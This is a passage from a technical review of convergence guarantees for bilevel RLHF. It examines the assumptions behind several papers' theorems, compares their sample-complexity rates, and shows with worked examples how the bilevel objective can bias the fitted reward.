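Gaur and colleagues' 2024 paper relies on large networks to make the bias term $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ small, citing a proof that it vanishes for overparameterised networks. Widening the network reduces the bias but violates the Fisher condition. In a task with 100 states and 10 actions, for example, the Fisher matrix has rank at most 900. A two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 20 inputs has 20,000 trainable first-layer weights, so at least 19,100 directions are redundant. Both conditions can hold if the network has exactly 900 parameters,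 all independent, but then it is locally equivalent to a table of probabilities.

The rank limit is less of an obstacle for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contributes up to 49,999 directions per context, so about 140,000 contexts could be enough for 7 billion weights. The bound on the sum of the eigenvalues matters more at that scale.

With too few parameters, the Fisher condition holds but no longer rules out bad stationary points. Suppose a policy with one parameter gives three answers with probabilities

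$$\tfrac13+\tfrac16\cos\theta,\qquad \tfrac13+\tfrac16\cos\big(\theta-\tfrac{2\pi}3\big),\qquad \tfrac13+\tfrac16\cos\big(\theta+\tfrac{2\pi}3\big).$$

The policy's Fisher information is at least $\tfrac1{12}$ everywhere. If only the first answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is $\tfrac13+\tfrac16\cos\theta$. At $\theta=\pi$ the gradient is zero and the reward is $\tfrac16$, although $\tfrac12$ is attainable. The theorem's inequality still holds because $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ is at least 0.60 here, which is larger than the 0.33 gap between those two rewards. A policy can therefore satisfy the Fisher condition and still have a useless guarantee, so the condition and the bias term have to be judged together.

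### A single best setting of the weights

Assumption 3 bounds the distance from a policy's weights to the best weights by a constant $L'$ times the value gap. The gap is zero for any optimal weights, so the assumption implies that only one setting of the weights is optimal.

Networks have many equivalent optima. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 64 neurons has $64!$ (about $10^{89}$) equivalent orderings. Optimal weights can also form a continuous curve. The small neural policy $\sigma\big(2\tanh(w_2\tanh w_1)\big)$ solves the two-answer problem with $\beta=1$ whenever $w_2\tanh w_1 \approx 0.549$. The settings $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0.721)$ and $(2, 0.570)$ are both optimal but lie about 1 apart, so no finite $L'$ works.

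Even a unique optimum would not be enough. If $J$ has gradients that change at a rate of at most $\alpha$, the gap near an interior maximum is at most $\tfrac\alpha2\|\lambda-\lambda^*\|^2$. Combining this with the assumption gives

$$\|\lambda-\lambda^*\| \le \frac{L'\alpha}2\,\|\lambda-\lambda^*\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\lambda-\lambda^*\| \ge \frac2{L'\alpha}$$

for every setting other than the optimum itself. No other weights could then lie close to the optimum, which contradicts its being in the interior. In the two-answer problem with a single log-odds parameter, a distance of 0.1 from the optimum requires $L'$ to be about 100, and a distance of 0.01 requires about 1,000.

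The assumption can hold when the maximum is on the boundary of the allowed parameter range and the objective slopes up to it. For example, suppose a policy's parameter is the probability $p$ itself, restricted to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and its expected reward is $p$. The gap between the expected reward and its maximum then equals the distance from $p$ to 0.9. But the 2024 algorithm does not restrict the policy's weights to a range, and softmax policies do not have this kind of maximum. Without a penalty, a softmax policy has no best finite weights.

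Gaur and colleagues describe the assumption as the nonlinear counterpart of requiring linearly independent features. Independent features make the best weights of a regularised log-linear policy unique, but the gap is quadratic in the distance. A more realistic assumption would bound the *squared* distance to the *nearest* optimum by a constant times the gap. Karimi and colleagues show that the PL inequality implies this bound.

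Reordering neurons would then cause no trouble, because the reward gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ depends on the policy and not on which weights produce it. Optima that correspond to different policies would still be a problem. The repair also has the slower rate of $\varepsilon^{-13/2}$ mentioned earlier, which raises the number of samples needed for a gap of 0.1 in the upper objective from $10^7$ to $10^{13}$, ignoring constants.

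### Smooth policies without gradient domination

Every version of the bilevel theory requires gradient domination for the policy step. Gaur et al. (2025) assume the PL inequality. Gaur et al. (2024) derive weak gradient domination for $J$ from the Fisher condition and the bias term, but assume it for $J+\sigma G$.

Proposition C.52 of the 2026 paper shows that a well-behaved policy need not have this property. It places the sine policy described earlier in a task with a single state that repeats for ever. All derivatives of the log-probabilities are bounded, and the critic faces no approximation problem, because the value of action $a$ is

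$$Q(a) = r(a) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\pi_\theta(\text{better answer}),$$

and a table with two entries represents it exactly. The policy still has its bad stationary point at $\theta=-\pi/2$. Smoothness, positive probabilities and an exact critic therefore do not imply gradient domination, in either its weak or its strong form.

The gradient vanishes at the bad point, where $p=\tfrac14$, because the probability stops changing with $\theta$. Every objective that depends on $\theta$ only through the policy is stationary there, including $J+\sigma G$ for every $\sigma$. A KL penalty towards equal probabilities does not help, because it is the same at the bad point and at the opposite extreme, where $p=\tfrac34$, so the gap between those two policies remains one half.

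In the cosine example, a KL penalty makes the trap worse. The probability of the better answer at $\theta=\pi$ is $\tfrac5{12}$, so the reward and the penalty both favour raising it, but any small change in $\theta$ lowers it. Gaur and colleagues prove that, for a reward difference of $u\ge0$, the gap at this point is at least

$$\frac u{12} + 0.014\,\beta .$$

With $u=1$, this is 0.097 at $\beta=1$ and 0.22 at $\beta=10$. The trap exists for every fitted reward that scores the better answer at least as high as the other, so updating the reward model does not necessarily remove it.

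A more general lemma explains the earlier result for networks whose hidden weights are all zero. If the derivative of every action probability with respect to the weights is zero, the objective's gradient is zero for every reward and penalty strength. Under mild smoothness conditions, the same reasoning applies to Gaussian policies whose mean comes from such a network.

These examples do not refute the 2024 or 2025 theorem. Gaur and colleagues note that a theorem that assumes the PL inequality separately is unaffected. The 2024 theorem's Fisher condition excludes the examples, because with one parameter the Fisher information is $p'(\theta)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which is zero wherever $p'(\theta)$ is zero. The Fisher condition is therefore the critical one for the policy step, and dropping it as unrealistic also removes the argument that rules out bad stationary points. *On the Global Optimum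 Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* adds that the condition implicitly guarantees exploration, while other algorithms need an explicit procedure for it.

The strongest defence is that domination needs to hold only at the parameters training visits. In the cosine example, a policy that starts at the reference probabilities with $\theta\approx1.2$ is on the good side of the valley at $2\pi/3$, so gradient ascent with small steps takes it to the optimum for $\beta=1$ without reaching the trap at $\pi$. For tabular softmax policies, *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* gives a local guarantee of this kind for any batch size. The defence also requires proof that the starting point lies in the good region and that noisy updates stay there. The 2024 paper proves neither, but the 2026 paper proves both for its restricted architecture.

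A strong KL penalty makes the local argument more plausible because it keeps the optimum near the reference policy. With a weak penalty, training has to move the policy further, so checking a condition at the initial weights gives less evidence that it holds at the final weights.

The reward model's objective $\Phi$ must also satisfy gradient domination, which a good policy class does not ensure. In the two-answer problem with the log-likelihood score and $\beta=1$, $\Phi$ has local minima at fitted reward differences of about $-1.9$ and 3.4. If the fitted difference starts below $-1.9$, the reward model strongly prefers the worse answer. The policy then gives that answer most of the time, so most sampled pairs contain two copies of it. Making the reward model more wrong produces more pairs of identical answers, which it predicts better than the pairs that would expose its error. Gradient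 ascent on $\Phi$ therefore drives the fitted difference towards minus infinity. Restricting the reward weights to values between the two minima would prevent this, but nobody knows the equivalent restriction for a large reward network.

### Realisability and Bellman closure

The upper problem has only a mild realisability condition. The reward class must contain a maximiser of $\Phi$, which is itself a maximum over that class, but need not contain people's true reward.

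The requirement on the critic is stricter. Assumption 5 requires Bellman closure, which means that the critic's class can approximate its own training targets. Each target is the immediate reward plus another critic's discounted estimate for the next step. Ordinary realisability requires the class to represent only the true value function.

A standard two-state example shows why the difference matters. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The critic class contains the functions with values $(c, 2c)$, including the true value function at $c=0$. The training targets computed from $(c, 2c)$ are $(2\gamma c, 2\gamma c)$, which is outside the class when $c \neq 0$. If the data contain both states equally often, the least-squares fit multiplies $c$ by $6\gamma/5$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the critic's error therefore grows by 8% on every pass, even though the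 class contains the true value function. If 90% of the data come from state 2, the factor is 0.92 and the critic converges. A projection like the one in the 2024 algorithm would keep the estimates bounded without making them correct.

A larger function class does not automatically satisfy the condition, because it can approximate more targets but also contains more functions whose targets it must approximate. In token-by-token generation, the critic must predict the average of another critic's output over next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. There is no general reason to expect a network of fixed depth to represent that average exactly. The condition is easy to meet when the whole answer counts as one action, because there is no next state and the target is the reward itself.

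A KL penalty adds its own difficulty. Proposition C.63 of the 2026 paper considers states $s$ between $-1$ and 1, actions $a=\pm1$, a uniform reference policy and policy scores $a\alpha s$ with one weight $\alpha$. The penalty depends on

$$\log\frac{\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = a\alpha s - \log\cosh(\alpha s).$$

The second term expands into an infinite series in $s^2$, $s^4$, $s^6$ and so on, and the relative sizes of the coefficients change with $\alpha$, so no finite list of fixed features can represent these functions for all $\alpha$. The same is true of the regularised value functions when the next state is always drawn from one of finitely many fixed distributions.

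The obstruction disappears if the policy distinguishes only finitely many groups of states and the critic's features can represent the rewards and transition probabilities. Gaur and colleagues also give a three-action exception in which the policy varies continuously with the state but the normalising term does not. A neural critic can learn new features and may approximate the functions well, but the 2024 theorem restricts the critic's weights to a small ball around their random initial values. The theorem's constant $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ allows for imperfect closure, but the error bound then cannot fall below an unknown level set by the approximation error.

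| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher non-degeneracy | Gaussian and Cauchy policies with linear means and independent features; softmax policies with redundant directions removed and probabilities bounded away from zero | Untied output layers; ReLU networks; neurons with no outgoing weights; nearly deterministic softmax policies |
| Small bias term | Tabular policies; sufficiently wide networks | Policies with too few parameters; in small finite tasks, making it small by widening the network breaks Fisher non-degeneracy |
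| Distance to the best weights at most proportional to the value gap | Some objectives with a unique, sharp maximum on the boundary | Any smooth objective with an interior maximum; networks with interchangeable neurons |
| Gradient domination for the policy | Regions where the Fisher condition holds and the bias is small; near the optimum of a tabular softmax policy | The sine and cosine policies; regions that include all-zero hidden weights, when better weights exist |
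| Gradient domination for the reward model | The two-answer problem with reward differences kept strictly between the two local minima | The same problem with unrestricted reward differences |
| Bellman closure | Whole answers treated as single actions, if the class contains the reward; finite groups of states with suitable features | Small critic classes that contain the true value but not the intermediate targets; fixed finite features with a general KL penalty |

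## Later bilevel results and what they gave up

The 2024 theorem bounds the distance to a global optimum under conditions that ordinary networks violate. Later papers report much better rates, but most bound only the gradient of the reward-fitting objective $\Phi$. They guarantee that the reward model is stationary, but not how good it is. In most of these papers, $\varepsilon$ bounds the *squared* gradient.

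### The 2025 theorem

In their 2025 paper, Gaur and colleagues keep the penalty method and its two copies of the policy. With $T$ reward updates, $K$ policy updates per round and $n$ samples per policy update, they bound the average squared gradient of $\Phi$ by

$$\frac1T + \frac{e^{-K}}{\sigma^2} + \frac1{\sigma^2 n} + \sigma^2 + \epsilon_{\text{approx}},$$

ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for cutting trajectories short. As before, $\sigma$ is the penalty method's small parameter and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the critic's approximation error. Setting $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$, $T = \varepsilon^{-1}$, $n = \varepsilon^{-2}$ and $K$ of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives a total of about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. For a gradient of length 0.1, or $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a million samples before constants.

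Because the target is a gradient, the theorem doesn't need gradient domination of $\Phi$, which fails even in the two-answer problem. It instead makes a stronger assumption about the policy, that $J + \sigma G$ satisfies the PL inequality for every reward and every small $\sigma$. The policy error then shrinks exponentially in $K$, compared with $1/K^2$ in the 2024 bound. The PL inequality also makes the 2024 theorem's unrealistic assumption about the distance to the best weights unnecessary.

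Part of the reported improvement comes from defining $\varepsilon$ differently. The paper lists its $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate next to the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate of a general bilevel method by Lesi Chen, Xu and Zhang (2024). But $\varepsilon$ measures the length of the gradient in the older rate and its squared length in the newer one, so both rates are $\delta^{-6}$ for a gradient of length $\delta$. The paper's real advance is an analysis for reinforcement learning, where gradient estimates are biased.

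That analysis omits the same factor as the 2024 proof. The critic's term should be $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}/\sigma^2$, which raises the floor on the squared gradient from $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ to $2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}$. The printed algorithm also rescales every policy step to a fixed length. These steps keep overshooting the optimum, so the exponential rate applies only to ordinary gradient steps.

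The paper also uses $\varepsilon^{-2}$ human comparisons per policy update, which is more than necessary. Comparisons affect only $G$, and the second policy's objective multiplies $G$ by $\sigma$, so about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ per update would be enough. Reaching a gradient of 0.1 would then take about 10,000 comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, out of the million samples.

### Differentiating the closed form

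The division by $\sigma$ is the reason $n$ has to be so large. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, from July 2026, avoids it. A hypergradient is the full gradient of $\Phi$, including the effect of the reward on the policy. Under an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the best policy has a closed form that one can differentiate directly. When a whole answer is a single action,

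$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(y) = \frac1\beta\Big(\nabla_\phi r(y) - \mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r\big]\Big).$$

Summing this quantity over the two sampled answers, multiplying by the log-likelihood of the label, and averaging gives the second term of $\nabla\Phi$. In the two-answer problem, this gives the exact value, $-0.020$, without second derivatives. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 48,000 labelled pairs. The penalty method with independent samples needed about ten million answers from each policy at $\sigma = 0.1$.

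The theorem requires only $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates with batches of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples up to logarithmic factors. Reaching a gradient norm of 0.1 therefore takes about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants.

In tasks with several steps, the expected sum of future reward gradients replaces $\nabla_\phi r$. The algorithm learns this sum the way a critic learns future reward, but with one output for each weight of the reward model, so a reward model with 7 billion weights would need a critic with 7 billion outputs.

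A network may also be unable to represent the closed-form policy. Two constants measure the mismatch, one in the log-probabilities themselves and the other in how they respond when the reward changes. A network can match the closed-form policy well for one reward and still respond wrongly to a change in it. Both constants remain in the bound however many samples the algorithm collects.

The policy objective must still satisfy the PL inequality, and its matrix of second derivatives must be invertible at the optimum the algorithm selects. Invertibility excludes networks with redundant weights. Together, the two conditions imply that the best setting of the weights is unique, although the paper presents invertibility as weaker than requiring uniqueness. Under the PL inequality, gradient ascent carries every starting point continuously to an optimum, so the optima in a connected region that gradient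 ascent doesn't leave form a single connected set. Invertibility makes the selected optimum isolated, so it is the only one.

For comparison, Gaur and colleagues (2026) report that in the tabular setting Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) need $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples and Zeng and colleagues (2026) need $\varepsilon^{-3}$, or about ten million and one million for a gradient of 0.1. These rates are slower than the newest neural ones, but this doesn't mean networks are easier to train. Yang, Gao and Yuan use the recursive equations for regularised values to work with the globally best policy, whereas the July paper assumes a PL inequality. Zeng and colleagues do assume PL-type and second-derivative conditions, but they bound the gradient at the best iterate, which a user would still have to identify.

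### A network with a few trainable coordinates

In November 2026, Gaur and colleagues reached $\varepsilon^{-2}$ without assuming the PL inequality. They derive the curvature they need from the architecture and the KL penalty. Their policy is

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{F_\alpha(s,a)},$$

where two smooth multilayer networks determine the score $F_\alpha$. As described earlier, training adjusts only a few coordinates $\alpha$. Their number $r$ stays the same however wide the layers are. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is zero, so training starts at the reference policy. States can be continuous, but the number of actions must be finite.

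The Fisher-type condition mentioned earlier requires that, at this starting point, the covariance matrix of the score's derivatives with respect to the $r$ coordinates has all its eigenvalues above some positive constant. A finite sample of starting states can certify this before training begins. Fisher non-degeneracy can't be checked this way because it has to hold at every setting of the weights.

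The covariance condition gives the KL divergence a curvature of at least some $a > 0$ at $\alpha = 0$. That curvature changes at a bounded rate, so it is still at least $a/2$ everywhere in a ball of small enough radius $R$. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ bound the first and second derivatives of expected reward with respect to $\alpha$. Apart from small terms due to the perturbation $\sigma$, the penalty weight must then satisfy

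$$\beta \ge \frac{4J_2}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4J_1}{a\beta} < \frac R4 .$$

Under the first inequality, the penalty outweighs any opposite curvature in the reward, so the policy objective is strongly concave in the ball. Under the second, the best policy in the ball lies within $R/4$ of the reference policy. A better policy may exist outside the ball, and Gaur and colleagues can rule this out for a larger region only by assuming the PL inequality there.

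The required penalty can be very strong. In the two-answer problem, let $\alpha$ be the log-odds of the better answer. Then $a = J_1 = \tfrac14$, $J_2 \approx 0.096$ and $R \approx 0.57$, so $\beta$ has to exceed about 28. At $\beta = 28$ the optimal policy gives the better answer 50.9% of the time, compared with 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 50% before training. These constants are the sharpest possible, and the paper's general bounds would require an even larger $\beta$. The requirement comes from the proof and not from the problem itself, which has no bad stationary point at any $\beta$.

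Because the policy stays this close to the reference, online comparisons are almost the same as offline ones. At $\beta = 28$ and a fitted difference of 1, the term in $\nabla\Phi$ that accounts for the policy's response is $-0.000035$, compared with $-0.020$ at $\beta = 1$. The theorem is therefore easiest to apply when the bilevel correction has little effect.

### Keeping the errors small after dividing by σ

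The algorithm keeps two policies and two critics and never retrains them from scratch. Each iteration does the following:

1. Estimate the gradients for both policies from the current critics and fresh comparisons.
2. Move each policy one step, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities on a stored set of states.
3. Estimate the gradient of $\Phi$ from the difference between the policies, and update the reward model.
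4. Move both critics one step towards the immediate reward plus their own discounted estimate for the next state.
5. Check that both policies are safely inside the ball. If either is too close to the edge, stop and return the initial reward model.

Step 3 divides a difference by $\sigma$, as in the earlier papers, but the algorithm now evaluates both policies on the same trajectories, weighted to account for their different probabilities. In the two-answer problem, a simple version samples from the first policy and weights each answer by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. About 37 answers are then enough to estimate the response term to within 10%, whether $\sigma$ is 1 or 0.1. When the policies are close, every ratio is close to 1, and the noise in the difference shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. For a long answer, the ratio is a product over many tokens, so the constant grows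 with length.

The critics need similar treatment. Each has the form

$$Q_w(s,a) = \sqrt m\,\tanh\big(w\cdot\psi(s,a)/\sqrt m\big),$$

with fixed features $\psi$ and trainable weights $w$. At the values the critics are trained towards, each one's error is of order $1/m$. Dividing two unrelated errors of that size by $\sigma$ would leave an error of order $1/(m\sigma)$, which doesn't shrink when $m = \varepsilon^{-1/2}$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon^{1/2}$. Gaur and colleagues prove that the errors nearly cancel, so that their difference is of order $\sigma/m$. For this type of critic, that supplies the step missing from the 2024 and 2025 proofs.

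This critic is very restricted, though, because its features must exactly represent the regularised value of every reward and policy that training might visit. A KL penalty can make this impossible for any finite list of features. The tanh also has less effect as accuracy improves, lowering an output of 1 by about 3% at $m = 10$ and by 0.3% at $m = 100$. In the analysis, the nonlinearity only adds error, which a linear critic on the same features would avoid.

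The proof also has to avoid a circular argument, because the curvature that keeps training inside the ball holds only inside the ball. Gaur and colleagues track a weighted sum of the squared distances between the policies and critics and their moving targets. Inside the ball, each iteration shrinks this sum by a constant factor on average, up to small errors. The step sizes are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ the random fluctuations are smaller than the safety margin. The probability that training ever reaches the edge of the ball is then at most of order $\varepsilon$.

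### What ten thousand samples buy

The algorithm runs for about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations with batches whose size is constant or grows only logarithmically. Reaching a gradient of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of $10^4$ samples, compared with $10^6$ for the 2025 bound, ignoring constants in both cases. The exponent matches a lower bound for a related class of problems. The algorithm may not need fewer human labels, because every iteration needs fresh comparisons. The total is again about 10,000, the same order as for the 2025 method with smaller batches of labels.

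In return, the theorem gives a stationary reward model and a locally best policy for it. But a stationary reward model can be badly wrong. Suppose the better answer has a fitted reward of $\tanh x$ and the worse one $-\tanh x$. These rewards are bounded, as the theorem requires. At $x = -3$, the model predicts that labellers will choose the worse answer 88% of the time. If the policy gives both answers about equally often, the gradient with respect to $x$ is only 0.006, so a reward model that starts there meets the target of 0.1 before any training.

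### A global guarantee for log-linear policies

Wu and colleagues regain a global guarantee by returning to log-linear policies. They start from the SAIL objective of Ding and colleagues, which merges the two levels into one objective for the policy. Their first theorem is that this objective is strongly concave within a distance $B$ of the initial weights if $\beta B < 0.174$. In that region the policy's implied rewards for two answers differ by at most 0.35, so it never predicts that more than 59% of labellers will prefer the same answer.

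The number 0.174 is the positive root of

$$-e^{2x} + \log\big(2 + e^{2x} + e^{-2x}\big),$$

and it results from a sign error. One part of the second derivative works against concavity, as the paper's own proof sketch notes, but the final inequality counts it in favour. With the sign corrected, the expression becomes $-e^{2x} - 2x$, which is negative for every $x \ge 0$, so the proof establishes no region of concavity.

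The theorem is false as stated, so a different proof would not fix it. Suppose labellers prefer one of two answers 90% of the time, the reference policy gives that answer with probability 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The SAIL objective is then convex at the initial weights. As the preferred answer becomes more likely, more of the sampled pairs contain two different answers, and the policy also gets better at predicting which one labellers will choose. These effects reinforce each other, so the objective rises at an increasing rate.

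The remedy is to subtract a second penalty, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Wu and colleagues call the result SAIL-RevKL. This divergence averages over the reference policy's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained policy's. For a log-linear policy, its second derivative is the covariance of the features under the current policy. Fisher non-degeneracy keeps that covariance above a positive constant, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the whole objective strongly concave. The idea survives the sign correction, with the requirement

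$$\gamma > 4e^{2\beta B} + 8\beta B ,$$

which is always more than 4.

Projected gradient ascent then reduces the gap in the regularised objective to $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, ignoring constants, or 460 for a gap of 0.01. The printed bound shrinks over time only if the objective's largest curvature is less than 1.62 times its smallest. This restriction arises because the proof converts between distance and objective value at every step, and converting only once, at the end, gives the same rate without it.

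The added penalty changes the optimum a lot. The SAIL objective starts at $-\log 2$ and can't exceed zero, so if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial policy, the divergence at the regularised optimum is at most $(\log 2)/\gamma$, or 0.17 at $\gamma = 4$. In the two-answer problem with $\beta = 1$, the SAIL objective is highest when the policy gives the better answer 69% of the time. $\gamma$ has to exceed 26 for the ball to contain that policy, and the regularised optimum then gives the better answer 50.4% of the time.

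Wu and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the SAIL objective by a multiple of $\gamma^2/\mu_\gamma^2$, where $\mu_\gamma$ is the curvature of the regularised objective. The theorem doesn't allow a small $\gamma$, so it doesn't guarantee that shrinking $\gamma$ makes the loss negligible. The experiments closest to the theory, which train only a language model's last layer, use $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.1. Last-layer training also has the redundant directions described earlier, which make the Fisher matrix singular unless one token's weights are fixed.

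For neural policies, the same paper has only its stationary-point result. This result requires no PL inequality or critic because SAIL has no separate policy problem to solve. Its constants are explicit and can be large. With a step size of 1 and a gradient variance of 1, reaching a squared gradient norm of 0.01 takes 1.3 million samples, although $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is only 10,000.

### Redefining the policy's response

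*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) drops the PL inequality in a different way. The policy must also satisfy a constraint, such as a safety budget, and the best such policy may be neither unique nor a smooth function of the reward. The paper therefore defines $\Phi$ as the expected loss of the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns.

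To differentiate this, they replace each reward $u$, where $|u| \le 1$, with a noisy one that is 2 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac u4$ and $-2$ otherwise. A reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625, so its average is still 0.5. The reward model then affects training only through these known probabilities. Multiplying the final loss by the sum of the derivatives of the sampled rewards' log-probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the response term, without differentiating through the training run.

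The returned policy's value under the fitted reward is within $\delta$, plus an approximation floor, of the best feasible value, and the policy violates the constraint by at most a similar amount. This requires $\delta^{-6}\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, or $10^{10}$ for $\delta = 0.1$ and a gradient of 0.1. The factor $\delta^{-6}$ arises because a training run takes about $\delta^{-2}$ samples, and its length increases both the noise in the gradient estimate and the curvature of $\Phi$, each of which contributes another $\delta^{-2}$. The guarantee for the policy still needs Fisher non-degeneracy at every setting of the weights.

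### Doing without a reward model

All the results so far concern a gradient or a gap that depends on a fitted or implied reward. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) works with the true expected reward. In each of $T$ updates, its algorithm shifts the policy's $d$ weights slightly in a random direction and samples $N$ pairs of trajectories, one from the original policy and one from the shifted policy. $M$ people then judge each pair. The share who prefer the shifted policy's trajectory gives an estimate of the difference in reward, and the average over pairs estimates how much the shift changed the expected reward. The algorithm then moves the weights forwards or backwards along that direction, in proportion to this average.

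Several people have to judge the same pair because the conversion from votes to rewards is nonlinear. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and the algorithm caps its estimates at $\pm1$. With one judge, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.73 and $-1$ otherwise, so it averages 0.46. More pairs with one judge each would not remove this bias.

The method works in environments with random outcomes, such as conversations, where DPO's closed form does not apply. It also allows preference models other than Bradley-Terry, as long as the function that links reward differences to choices is known. For trajectories of length $H$, Zhang and Ying prove convergence to a stationary policy at the rate

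$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N},$$

up to a constant. Bringing each term down to $\varepsilon$ takes $TNM$ of order $H^3d^8\varepsilon^{-5}$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms. With only 100 weights, $H = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{21}$. A variant that shifts a few randomly chosen weights at a time has the same rate.

In the table, $\varepsilon$ bounds the quantity in the third column, and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors except where shown.

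| Work | Policy class | Target | Main condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Tabular | Squared gradient of $\Phi$ | Finite states and actions | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues | Tabular | Squared gradient of $\Phi$, best iterate | PL-type and second-derivative conditions | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | General | Squared gradient of $\Phi$, apart from a floor | PL inequality for $J+\sigma G$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
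| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* | General | Squared gradient of $\Phi$, apart from a floor | PL inequality for $J$; isolated optimum | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Multilayer networks with $r$ trainable coordinates | Squared gradient of $\Phi$ for the locally best policy | Covariance condition at the start; strong KL penalty; exact critic features | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
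| Wu and colleagues, SAIL-RevKL | Log-linear, in a bounded set | Gap in the regularised SAIL objective | Fisher non-degeneracy; large $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Wu and colleagues, SAIL | Any differentiable | Squared gradient of the SAIL objective | Smooth objective; unbiased gradients | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | General | Squared gradient of the redefined $\Phi$, with a policy value gap of $\delta$ plus a floor | Fisher non-degeneracy at all weights | $\delta^{-6}\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
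| Zhang and Ying | General, with $d$ weights | Stationarity of the true expected reward | Known link between rewards and choices | $H^3d^8\varepsilon^{-5}$ comparisons |

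## Whether the optimum is the policy people prefer

A proof of global optimality applies only to the objective that the algorithm maximises. In the bilevel formulation, that objective measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the current policy's outputs. Even if every assumption held and training found the exact maximum, the resulting policy could differ from the best one under people's true reward.

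### A score that ignores the strength of a preference

As noted earlier, the 2024 paper by Gaur and colleagues scores comparisons by the predicted probability instead of its logarithm. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer one answer and the model predicts that choice with probability $P$. Up to a constant, the expected score is

$$qP + (1-q)(1-P) = (1-q) + (2q-1)P .$$

This is linear in $P$, so the best prediction is $P = 1$ whenever $q$ is above one half. If 70% of people prefer the answer, predicting 1 scores 0.70, while the accurate prediction of 0.7 scores 0.58. On a fixed set of comparisons between two answers, a 51% majority and a 99% majority both drive the fitted reward difference to infinity. These results are calculated from the paper's definition of the score, but the paper doesn't state them.

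When the policy also generates the comparisons, as in the two-answer problem with $\beta = 1$, the optimum is the fitted difference of 1.32 given earlier. The policy then gives the better answer 79% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. The correct KL-regularised policy would give it 51% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

Statisticians call a score proper if reporting the true probability maximises its expected value. Chakraborty and colleagues use the logarithm, which is proper, and restoring it would fix this problem. It would also stay bounded, because the rewards are bounded.

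### A reward model that chooses its own test

Even with the logarithm, the fitted reward difference at the bilevel optimum in the two-answer problem was 0.8, below the true value of 1. The bias is larger when preferences are stronger. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first of two answers, so the true reward difference is $\log 9 \approx 2.197$. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the fitted difference is $\phi$, the best policy gives the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(\phi)$.

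Two answers sampled from this policy differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and identical answers give a loss of $\log 2$, so the expected loss is

$$\big[1 - 2p(1-p)\big]\log 2 + 2p(1-p)\big[-0.9\log\sigma(\phi) - 0.1\log\sigma(-\phi)\big].$$

| | $\phi = 2.197$ (true) | $\phi = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Chance that the two answers differ | 0.18 | 0.39 |
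| Loss when they differ | 0.325 | 0.413 |
| Overall loss | 0.627 | 0.583 |

The true reward predicts each informative comparison better, but its policy produces fewer of them. The loss is smallest at $\phi \approx 1.1$, half the true difference. The policy then gives the first answer 75% of the time instead of 90%. If the second answer is worth 0, expected reward falls from 1.98 to 1.65, and regularised value is 0.09 below its maximum. These figures are again calculated from the definitions.

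The bias depends on how strongly the policy responds to the reward:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Fitted difference (true: 2.197) | Policy's probability of the better answer | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 82% | Nearly 100% |

The 2026 theorem that replaces the PL assumption requires a strong KL penalty, so in this example it would apply only where the bias is small.

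Gaur and colleagues discuss the same effect in an appendix to that 2026 paper. They split the loss into the entropy of people's labels, which measures how unpredictable the labels are, and the reward model's prediction error:

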